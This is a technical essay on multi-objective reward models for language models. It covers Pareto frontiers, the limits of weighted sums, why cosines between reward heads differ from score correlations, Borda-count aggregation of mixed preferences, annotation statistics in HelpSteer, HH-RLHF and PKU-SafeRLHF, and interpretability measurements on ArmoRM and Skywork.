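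The balanced response is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option dominates it. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) applies Pareto optimality to whole policies. The Pareto optimal options together make up the Pareto frontier. All three responses are on it, because the only way to improve on the balanced one in helpfulness is to give up all of its safety, and vice versa. A response with scores $(0.3, 0.4)$ would be off the frontier.

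On a graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The response with the highest total is the last one the line touches as it moves outward. The point $(0.4,0.4)$ lies inside the line that joins the two extremes, so the moving line always passes it before it reaches at least one of them. A balanced response with scores of $(0.6,0.6)$ would lie outside that line and would win for any helpfulness weight between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest on safety. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) states the general result that linear weights can recover only the convex parts of a frontier, meaning those that bulge outward. A gate changes the slope from prompt to prompt, but the line for each prompt is still straight, so the same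 limit applies.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. A policy that gives each extreme response half the time averages $(0.5, 0.5)$, which beats $(0.4, 0.4)$ on both objectives. If only averages count and the policy can mix responses freely, the dent in the frontier disappears, and every point that remains on it scores highest, or ties for highest, under some choice of weights. But a person who asks about a blocked drain gets one answer, and a good average doesn't help someone who gets the unsafe one. *Dynamic Reward Weighting* also argues that real training can leave dents, because a network's objective scores are highly nonlinear in its parameters. *ParetoHqD* says only that such frontiers "may arise" in alignment tasks, and I would treat their frequency as an open question.

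The drift penalty also softens the limit. Suppose the starting model gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, the weights are equal and $\beta = 0.1$. The best penalized policy then gives the balanced response a probability of about 16% and each extreme about 42%.

### Why the cosine between heads is not the correlation between scores

Two heads at a right angle can still rank responses identically, as an earlier example showed, because the hidden states matter as well as the angle. For heads $w_a$ and $w_b$, the correlation between the scores is

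$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_a, r_b) = \frac{w_a^\top \Sigma\, w_b}{\sqrt{w_a^\top \Sigma\, w_a}\,\sqrt{w_b^\top \Sigma\, w_b}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The formula reduces to the cosine if all coordinates vary equally and independently. For comparing responses, the relevant $\Sigma$ is that of the differences between responses to the same prompt.

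The table gives two-dimensional cases in which each coordinate has a variance of 1. The last column is the share of response pairs that the two heads rank in opposite order, assuming the differences between hidden states are normally distributed around zero. That share is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two heads' scores.

| Heads | Cosine | Correlation of hidden coordinates | Correlation of scores | Pairs in opposite orders |
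|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% |
| $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 20% |
| $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 50% |
| $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ | 0.8 | −0.9 | −0.36 | 62% |
| $(1,0)$ and $(-1,2)$ | −0.45 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 35% |

Even heads with a cosine of 0.8 can disagree about most pairs of responses. Nadaf's software would label the last pair of heads "in-conflict", although their scores tend to rise together.

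The difference can be large in real networks. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B to separate true statements from false ones. Like a reward head, a probe is a single weight vector. They trained probes on several kinds of truth, such as definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds, and measured how well each worked on the other kinds. The plain cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in these results, while the covariance-weighted cosine (the formula above) explained 98%. The hidden states had 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all their variation lay along fewer than 100. The other dimensions count fully in the plain cosine but barely affect any score. If reward heads behave like these probes, noise in those dimensions would pull their plain cosines toward zero.

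The cosine also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Multiplying the toy model's first hidden coordinate by ten and dividing each head's first weight by ten leaves every score unchanged, but raises the cosine between the helpfulness and safety heads from 0.80 to 0.99. The same choice arises in Llama models, because their last normalization step multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which an analyst could count as part of either the hidden state or the head.

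*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) discusses whitening, a rescaling that gives the hidden states equal variance in every direction, as one way to fix the choice. If the hidden states are centered, the cosine between two heads after whitening equals the correlation between their scores. Whitening multiplies a head's weights by $\Sigma^{1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states. A direction computed from example pairs is a difference between hidden states, so whitening multiplies it by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ instead. The angle between these two kinds of "safety direction" can therefore grow or shrink.

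The cosine gives the effect on one score of moving the hidden state along the other head's weight vector, as in the toy model, but it determines whether the heads conflict only when it is 1 or −1. The heads rank every pair of responses the same way at 1 and in opposite ways at −1. At any value in between, some differences between hidden states raise both scores while others raise one and lower the other, and only data can show which kind is common. The cosine also doesn't show how the earlier layers computed the hidden state, and a conflict between neurons would be in those layers.

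### Hidden context and the Borda count

Everything so far assumes that the objectives have separate scores. Many reward models instead learn one score from pooled comparisons, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged safety. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they applied. They proved that Bradley-Terry training combines such judgments according to the Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century Frenchman. The Borda count of a response $a$ is its average chance of winning against the responses in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

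$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$, and $p(a,a)$ counts as 0.5.

Suppose 60% of comparisons are about helpfulness, where the order of three responses from best to worst is A, B, C, and the other 40% are about safety, where the order is B, C, A. Perhaps A gives full but risky instructions, B gives a safer method, and C is a vague version of B.

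| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 | −1.24 |

A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, but the Bradley-Terry model scores B highest and predicts that A beats B only 42% of the time.

This happens because minimizing the loss makes each response's average predicted win rate equal its average observed win rate. For B, the predicted win rates of about 58% against A and 82% against C add up to 140%, as do the observed rates of 40% and 100%. Raising a response's score always raises its average predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the responses in the same order as their Borda counts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace the identity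 behind it to Zermelo.

Without C, A would score higher than B, because only their direct comparison would remain. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on what else was in the comparison set. Halpern and colleagues are particularly concerned about near-copies, since a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways and each extra phrasing counts as another opponent. Preprocessing can also change the ranking. Many developers replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which turns the rule into a count of majority wins, known as the Copeland rule. In the example, A then comes first with two wins, even though the annotators' votes are the same.

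The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random from a finite set, and a score function that can take any value for any response. Halpern and colleagues relax the uniform choice by averaging over whatever distribution supplied the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof allows for a penalty on large scores, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without the penalty. Real reward models learn from sparse comparisons, usually a single pair per prompt, and share parameters across prompts, so the Borda count is an idealization of what they do.

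With enough data, regression on ratings instead recovers the average rating, so strong feelings count in full. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, option *a* is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, *b* is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and *c* is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, so regression puts *a* first, and a majority prefers *a* to each alternative. But the Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so Bradley-Terry training puts *b* first. The two methods agree on the order when hidden context acts like the same random noise on every option, but no method can recover average values from comparisons in general. If half the annotators value a response at 3 and half at −1, its average value is 1, and they split evenly between it and an alternative worth 0. They split the same way if the values are 1 and −3, even though the average is then −1.

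ArmoRM's heads learned from ratings, so they avoid the Borda effect. But its gate learned from pooled comparisons by annotators who applied different criteria. The theorem doesn't apply exactly to the gate, because the gate can only reweight 19 fixed scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context in a trained model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B as a reward model on helpfulness comparisons, on harmlessness comparisons, and on both together. With the original labels, the combined model could guess the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to elicit harm. It judged those by harmlessness and ordinary requests by helpfulness, much as a gate would, without having one. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer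 to a jailbreak prompt (one designed to get around safety training) above a safe answer:

| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the agreement on helpfulness, but it scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases. Label noise may explain some of these cases, since GPT-3.5's labels matched the human labels only 63% of the time on the same criterion.

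### The case for a single number

A single number is still useful despite these losses. Training has to make each response either more or less likely, and a system that picks the best of 16 responses has to pick one. Both require a trade-off between the dimensions, and a formula at least makes that trade-off explicit.

A single number can also represent preferences that a weighted sum cannot. Lecture notes from Columbia University prove the standard theorem that if a preference over finitely many options is complete (it compares every pair) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), some function gives better options higher numbers. One such function scores each option by the number of options it is at least as good as. A developer who wants $(0.4,0.4)$ first, then $(0,1)$, then $(1,0)$ can score them 3, 2 and 1. The failure to select the balanced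 response therefore comes from the linear weights rather than from the use of a single number.

Simple nonlinear rules can select the balanced response. Taking the lower of the two scores gives 0, 0 and 0.4, so the balanced response wins. Tchebycheff scalarization picks the response whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. With the ideal at $(1,1)$ and equal weights, those shortfalls are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, so the balanced response also wins under this rule. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-objective reinforcement learning outside language models, found a smoothed version of Tchebycheff scalarization the most robust of the alternatives it tried on strongly non-convex frontiers. The rule needs an ideal point, which *GraphAllocBench* had to estimate during training.

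Bradley-Terry scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. This constant cancels when we compare the weighted sums of two responses to the same prompt, but not when we compare their minimums, because adding 5 to every helpfulness score could change which objective is lowest. Nonlinear rules therefore suit heads trained on ratings better than heads trained on comparisons.

A weighted sum can sometimes enforce a strict priority. If safety and helpfulness are whole numbers from 0 to 4, $5 \times \text{safety} + \text{helpfulness}$ always ranks the safer response first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. But reward models output decimals, so a response with a predicted safety score 0.1 lower would still rank first if its helpfulness score were more than half a point higher.

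Linear heads on frozen features can fail even when annotators agree completely. Suppose the only feature is length, three responses have lengths of 0, 1 and 1.1, and everyone prefers 1 to 1.1 and both to 0. The best-fitting weight on length is positive because two of the three comparisons clearly favor the longer response. The fitted head therefore ranks 1.1 above 1, which every annotator disagrees with. Halpern and colleagues present a general theorem of this kind for linear rewards and report that the failure extends to richer function classes. A different score function could represent the unanimous order, so this loss also comes from restricting the form of the score.

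Any single score, whether or not it is a weighted sum, also fails to distinguish two responses that someone considers equally good from two where they simply consider neither better. For example, someone may think that neither a full answer nor a tactful refusal is better, and still think so after one of them is slightly improved. If they had considered the two equally good, the improvement should have made that one better. Scores can't represent this preference because any two numbers are either equal or ordered. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) reviews results that represent such incomplete preferences with several utility functions, where one option is better only if all the functions agree.

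A single score also can't show whether a middling value reflects agreement or disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response. The visible text explained 0.53 of the variation in the pooled data, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone. This drop revealed the mixed criteria without any labels for them. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of the distribution cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% in one version of the model, without reducing agreement on helpfulness. This ranking still used one number per response, but disagreement affected that number.

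Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If a third of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce that pattern. Bradley-Terry training gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which drops the score and trains a policy to do as well as possible in pairwise comparisons against any rival policy. In this example, the policy would give each response a third of the time.

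## What human ratings say before any model is trained

If annotators give two attributes the same rating almost every time, heads trained on those ratings will be nearly alike, regardless of how the network represents the attributes. Some apparent conflicts between attributes also come from how developers collected the labels.

### Five ratings for every response

More than 95% of the 10,681 prompts in HelpSteer2 come from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. Each prompt has two responses from different sources. Most responses came from several generations of Nvidia's models, and human writers wrote about 6%. At least three annotators rated each response on all five attributes, and Nvidia added two more annotators when the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points.

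*HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier Nvidia dataset, HelpSteer, with the same five attributes. One model wrote all the responses, up to four per prompt, and a single annotator rated each response without comparing it with the others. The table shows how each attribute correlates with helpfulness in both datasets and how well annotators agreed in the final version of HelpSteer2.

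| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.548 |

None of these attributes correlates negatively with helpfulness. Correctness correlates very strongly with it, while verbosity in HelpSteer2 barely correlates with it.

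The correlations depend on which responses the annotators saw. The newer models used for HelpSteer2 wrote coherent text nearly every time, and the average coherence rating rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation between coherence and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 to this, since an attribute that hardly varies can't explain much of the variation in helpfulness. They suggest that correctness matters more there for the same reason, because when every response is clear, the better one is the one that gets the facts right. This pattern might well reverse for responses from models that rarely make factual errors.

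### What a correlation of 0.943 leaves over

Human ratings of correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943, so a linear prediction from correctness accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness (0.943² ≈ 0.89). That prediction is typically off by about 0.4 points on the five-point scale.

The published means, standard deviations and correlation imply that the squared difference between a response's helpfulness and correctness ratings averages about 0.19. The released ratings are whole numbers, so when the two ratings differ, their squared difference is at least 1. Therefore, at most about 19% of responses can have different ratings for helpfulness and correctness. The same calculation for HelpSteer gives at most 29%.

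The overlap between helpfulness and correctness ratings limits how far apart the two heads can be. With least-squares regression on a frozen backbone, the difference between the two heads' weight vectors equals the vector that the same regression would produce for the difference between the two ratings. On HelpSteer2, that rating difference is zero for at least 81% of responses, so anything that distinguishes the heads has to come from the remaining 19% or less. ArmoRM's heads for these attributes were trained on the original HelpSteer, where the overlap is smaller but still large. If their weight vectors point in similar directions, the ratings alone could explain it.

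Correctness and helpfulness overlap partly by definition. Nvidia's researchers define correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors, so an accurate answer that omits half of what the user needs should lose points for both. In HelpSteer, correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness (the square of their 0.8525 correlation), and adding the other three attributes raises this only to 73.0%.

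I would still treat the two as separate attributes. A correct answer to a question the user didn't ask should get a different rating on each. Such cases may be disproportionately important, but the 10,681 prompts contain few of them, so a model trained on this data has little evidence about how the two attributes differ.

### Agreement, filtering and shared errors

Wang and colleagues measure agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighting is quadratic, so a 4-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a 1-point one.

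Agreement was initially poor, at 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.169 for coherence. These figures rose to 0.706 and 0.387 after Nvidia clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three most similar sets of ratings. Nvidia then dropped prompts where the remaining helpfulness ratings for either response differed by more than 2 points. This removed about 10% of the samples and produced the final figures in the table. In total, the filtering excluded about half of all annotations.

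Filtering removes real differences of opinion along with mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can disagree because of individual preferences, and chose the 2-point limit as a compromise. If one annotator rated a blunt but accurate answer 4 for helpfulness and another rated it 1 because of its tone, the final filter would drop that prompt. Helpfulness and correctness may be more likely to differ in such disputes, so the filter may have raised their correlation. A model trained on the filtered data also can't learn which responses divide people, although Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that this kind of disagreement can reveal hidden criteria.

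The remaining noise affects attributes unequally. If two annotators agree at $\kappa$, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of a three-person average, meaning its expected correlation with the average from three new annotators:

$$\rho_3 = \frac{3\kappa}{1+2\kappa}$$

This gives about 0.92 for helpfulness and 0.69 for coherence. Random noise weakens correlations, so coherence may appear more distinct from helpfulness than it is. The usual correction, which assumes independent errors, would raise the correlation from 0.498 to about 0.62.

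That assumption fails for correctness. If annotators' errors on helpfulness and correctness were independent, the two averages could correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if the underlying qualities were identical. The observed correlation is 0.943. The comparison is rough, because kappa only approximates the reliability the formula requires and the final labels are rounded. But a lower estimate of agreement widens the gap. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compared each annotator with the others and estimated a single annotator's reliability at 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.63 for correctness, which would lower the limit to about 0.83.

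The likely explanation is that the same people rated both attributes, so an annotator's error on one tends to recur on the other. A halo effect would cause such shared errors, because a good overall impression raises the ratings of specific qualities. An oversight would too, because an annotator who misses a false claim will overrate both correctness and helpfulness. The published statistics can't separate these causes. Having different annotators rate each attribute of the same response would remove both kinds of shared error, and the drop in the correlation would show how much they had contributed.

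### Variation between prompts and between responses

The correlations above pool responses to thousands of prompts, whereas a reward model used for training or for picking the best answer mainly has to compare responses to the same prompt. For each attribute, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the share of the variance in ratings that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. A share of 1 would mean that all responses to a prompt get the same rating, and a share near 0 means that one response's rating is almost no help in predicting the rating of another response to that prompt.

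| Attribute | Between-prompt share, HelpSteer2 | Between-prompt share, HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Correctness | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Coherence | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Complexity | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Verbosity | 0.00 | 0.46 |

Complexity depends mostly on the prompt in both datasets. Almost any model uses expert language to answer a question about tax law but not to write a birthday greeting. A head trained to predict complexity can therefore do fairly well by recognizing the kind of prompt, but this doesn't help it choose between two responses to the same prompt.

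Verbosity in HelpSteer2 shows the opposite pattern, with almost all of its variation between responses to the same prompt. The dataset's design probably explains this. The two responses to a prompt always came from different sources, and Nvidia generated some with randomly chosen attribute settings to vary the style. In HelpSteer, one model answered each prompt up to four times, so the responses were presumably closer in length. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski caution that the datasets also differ in annotators and rating procedure, and that their analysis can't separate these influences.

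The shares change how we should read the correlations with helpfulness. If $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the between-prompt shares of two attributes, their pooled correlation is approximately

$$r = \sqrt{s_a s_b}\;r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-s_a)(1-s_b)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

where $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the prompts' average levels and $r_{\text{within}}$ the correlation among responses to the same prompt. For verbosity and helpfulness in HelpSteer, this becomes $0.256 = 0.33\,r_{\text{between}} + 0.64\,r_{\text{within}}$. A within-prompt correlation of 0.40 would fit if the prompt averages were unrelated. So would a within-prompt correlation of zero, if prompts with longer answers also tended to get more helpful ones.

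Wang and colleagues interpret the fall from 0.256 to 0.060 to mean that length influenced the HelpSteer2 annotators less. The different mix of responses could also explain the fall, even if people judged length the same way. In HelpSteer2, the between-prompt term is close to zero, so 0.060 is a fair estimate of the relation among responses to the same prompt.

The pooled correlation of 0.181 between complexity and helpfulness may understate how closely the two are related among responses to the same prompt. If the prompts' average complexity and helpfulness are unrelated, the within-prompt correlation is about 0.30. The same adjustment hardly changes the correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness, because both vary almost entirely within prompts.

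Regression on ratings teaches a model how average ratings differ between prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss ignores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the effect by training small reward models on HelpSteer, one version with ordinary regression and another with a loss that ignored each prompt's average rating. They then kept the 30% of responses that each version scored highest across all test prompts. With 1.7-billion-parameter models, people had rated the ordinary version's selections 0.118 points higher than the other version's. But the version that ignored the averages was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%.

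Differences between prompts account for far more of the variation in released reward models' scores than in human ratings. On HelpSteer2's validation responses, the share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for six such models, compared with about zero for human helpfulness ratings. For ArmoRM, it was 0.51 for the helpfulness head and 0.81 for the combined score, perhaps because the gate's weights change with the prompt. A correlation between two heads' scores over a mixed set of prompts may therefore mostly reflect how the heads score prompts rather than which responses they prefer.

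### Helpfulness and harmlessness from separate conversations

The best-known data on helpfulness and harmlessness is HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected as two separate sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful output and chose the more harmful response, which counts as the rejected one in training. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

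For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers trained reward models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons, and the share from each set ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other. The researchers concluded that the two objectives are partly anti-correlated. Mixing in comparisons of text summaries did not hurt performance this way, so combining different kinds of data isn't enough to cause the effect.

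Larger models were better at learning from the helpfulness and harmlessness data together. Giving harmlessness ten times its normal weight in the loss lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that large models are better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones, and score each kind accordingly.

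A result below chance shows that a rule learned from one set fails on the other. It doesn't show that the same response is better on one quality and worse on the other, because the two sets contain different conversations. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) found that the two subsets they used shared only 0.86% of prompts and that no pair had opposite labels, and they call the conflict primarily distributional. But with so few shared prompts, there was little chance of finding opposite labels. A simple rule such as "an answer beats a refusal" could explain the results, since it would often be right in ordinary conversations and wrong when someone is trying to provoke harm.

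The collection method probably sharpened the contrast. Because crowdworkers continued each hostile conversation with the more harmful response, later turns rarely contained a good way to handle a dangerous request. The Anthropic researchers write that a model could score well on such prompts by saying little more than "I can't answer that". They would have preferred to reward responses that explain why a request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it, since these would be both helpful and harmless. The labels are also noisy, as the researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

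The meaning of "rejected" varies within the released data too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the responses in 49,388 HH-RLHF pairs, and it judged 87.2% of the rejected ones safe. One of these rejected responses refuses to give out a senator's home address. Only 8% of the pairs combined a safe preferred response with an unsafe rejected one.

### Two labels on the same pair

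A conflict is a pair of responses in which the more helpful one is less safe. Counting conflicts directly requires helpfulness and harmlessness labels on the same pair. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which 28 annotators, working with an AI system, compared each pair once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The frequency of conflicts can differ greatly from the below-chance results on HH-RLHF.

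Bhandari and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how the labels relate. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on one objective using direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They then measured the share of the other objective's pairs in which the model had shifted toward the preferred response. A share of 50% means no overall shift, and a lower share means that training on one objective worked against the other.

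| Labels | Trained on | Tested on | Shifted toward the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 41.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 38.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 73.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 51.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 45.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 51.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 84.3% |
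| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 85.8% |

Helpfulness and harmlessness work against each other in HH-RLHF but not in PKU-SafeRLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training moved the model toward the safer response in nearly three quarters of pairs, and harmlessness training moved it toward the more helpful response in 51.4%. If the two labels conflicted in most pairs, we would expect both figures to be well below 50%. If they nearly always agreed, the second figure should be far above 51.4%. The actual share of conflicting pairs is probably somewhere in between, but we can't determine it from these results because a model can learn features, such as length or tone, that happen to serve both objectives. Honesty and instruction following overlap strongly in UltraFeedback, but those ratings come from GPT-4, so they don't show that people see the two qualities as equally close.

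A harmlessness label in PKU-SafeRLHF also indicates only which response is safer. In the 43,452 pairs examined for *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe, so most of these comparisons were between two harmful answers. In such a pair, safety would conflict with helpfulness if the safer response were simply vaguer, but not if it were better written and less extreme.

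*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) uses clinical data to compare pairwise preferences with clinicians' ratings of the same answers on several safety criteria. Depending on the criterion, the preferred answer was rated no safer than the rejected one in 39.0% to 46.0% of votes. These figures include ties, so they are an upper limit on how often the preferred answer was rated less safe. In 19.8% of votes, the preferred answer had no advantage on any safety criterion.

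Annotators also agree less often when they have to weigh helpfulness against safety themselves. In *Safe RLHF*, they agreed on 69.0% of comparisons for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, but only 61.7% for overall preference. With the switch to overall preference, the share of labels that passed quality inspection fell from at least 90% to below 80%. People who agree on which answer is more helpful and which is safer can still disagree on which is better overall, and a single label records only their final choice. The broader task may also have been harder to explain, which would lower agreement even if the two qualities didn't conflict.

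Any conflict rate also depends on the prompts. Language models wrote at least 77% of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, and Ji and colleagues designed them to cover 19 categories of harm at three levels of severity. Helpfulness and safety have far more opportunity to conflict on these prompts than on everyday questions, so the conflict rate in this dataset would probably overstate how often they conflict in ordinary use.

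## Measurements on released reward models

Two projects have examined publicly available reward models to find out how different qualities relate inside a trained network, rather than in people's ratings. Nadaf used the *reward-lens* software to compare ArmoRM, which has 19 heads and a gate, with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 ("Skywork" below), which has one head. Huo and colleagues built the MRMBench benchmark and tested 35 models on it. Neither project found a conflict between preference dimensions in the hidden states, but neither used a method well suited to finding one.

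### How reward-lens takes a score apart

Each of the 32 layers in ArmoRM and Skywork has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Both parts add a vector to the token's hidden state. The hidden state that reaches the head is therefore a sum of 65 vectors: the token's starting vector and the outputs of 64 parts. Because the head is linear, the score is also a sum:

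$$r = w\cdot h_{\text{start}} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{31}\big(w\cdot \text{attn}_\ell + w\cdot \text{mlp}_\ell\big) + b$$

(A normalization step comes just before the head. Nadaf treats it as part of $w$, so the decomposition is slightly simplified.)

The Reward Lens cuts this sum off after a given layer and projects the partial result onto $w$. For a pair of responses, the gap between the two projections shows how much of the final preference is visible along $w$ at that depth. Component attribution lists the 65 terms separately and credits each one to the part that produced it. Both methods only observe the network, while the third, activation patching, changes it. The software runs the model on the preferred response, replaces one part's output with that part's output on the rejected response, and records how far the score falls.

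Nadaf ran the observational methods on about 695 RewardBench pairs per model, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. RewardBench sorts its pairs by kind of prompt, so the group for each quality presumably combines the subsets closest to it. For ArmoRM, $w$ was the mean of the 19 heads' weight vectors.

### Cosines between quality directions

The cosines between four directions, one for each quality, give the clearest result on how preference dimensions relate. They range from 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork and from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM. The software classed no pair as orthogonal or in conflict, using labels from Google DeepMind research on reward terms in policy training. Taken at face value, the positive cosines mean that moving a hidden state toward "safer" also moves it toward "more helpful" in both models.

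Skywork has only one head, so its four directions must be average differences between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses. For ArmoRM, the software can also use the heads' weight vectors as directions, and the paper doesn't specify which method produced ArmoRM's cosines.

Directions computed as preferred minus rejected tend to point the same way, because a preferred response is usually better in several respects at once. Whatever the network uses to represent "better response" appears in all four averages. Suppose this shared component is $(2,0)$, the part specific to helpfulness is $(0,1)$ and the part specific to safety is $(0,-1)$. The two directions are then $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, and their cosine is

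$$\frac{2\cdot 2 - 1\cdot 1}{\sqrt5\,\sqrt5} = 0.6$$

The software would label this pair "aligned", even though the parts specific to helpfulness and safety point in opposite directions. If those parts were instead at right angles to each other and to the shared component, the cosine would be 0.5 if all three had the same length, and 0.8 if the shared component were twice as long as each specific part. Values like those in Skywork can therefore arise even if the qualities have nothing in common beyond the shared component.

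Another of Nadaf's measurements suggests that a shared component is present. It uses directions for six concepts, computed from pairs of responses that do or don't display the concept, and compares each direction with $w$:

| Concept | Cosine with $w$, Skywork | Cosine with $w$, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 0.074 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | −0.052 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.080 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.047 |
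| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.062 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.080 |

The cosines for confidence and hedging are both positive in both models, though one would expect opposite signs because the concepts are close to opposites. The most likely reason is that the responses chosen to display a concept were also better, or at least fuller, than the ones they were paired with.

Subtracting the average of the four quality directions from each of them would not fix this. Four vectors of equal length that add up to zero always have an average pairwise cosine of −1/3, so the correction could create apparent conflicts. A better control would remove a shared component estimated from separate pairs. An even better one would use pairs in which the more helpful response is the less safe one, which researchers could select from PKU-SafeRLHF. In Nadaf's data, every direction points toward the response that RewardBench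 marks as preferred, so a trade-off between two qualities is unlikely to appear.

### Concept alignment and the missing gate

The concept directions align much less with ArmoRM's score than with Skywork's. The highest cosine is 0.080 for ArmoRM and 0.340 for Skywork. Nadaf concludes that no single linear concept direction aligns well with ArmoRM's reward signal. ArmoRM's cosines are small, but larger than random directions would typically give.

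The gap could also come from noise in ArmoRM's heads. Wang and colleagues fitted them by regression on a frozen network, whereas Skywork's developers trained its head together with the rest of the network. Regression on a frozen network can leave large weights in dimensions that barely affect the scores, and these weights lower the cosines. Averaging 19 vectors for different qualities, including verbosity, also makes it harder to compare the result with a single concept.

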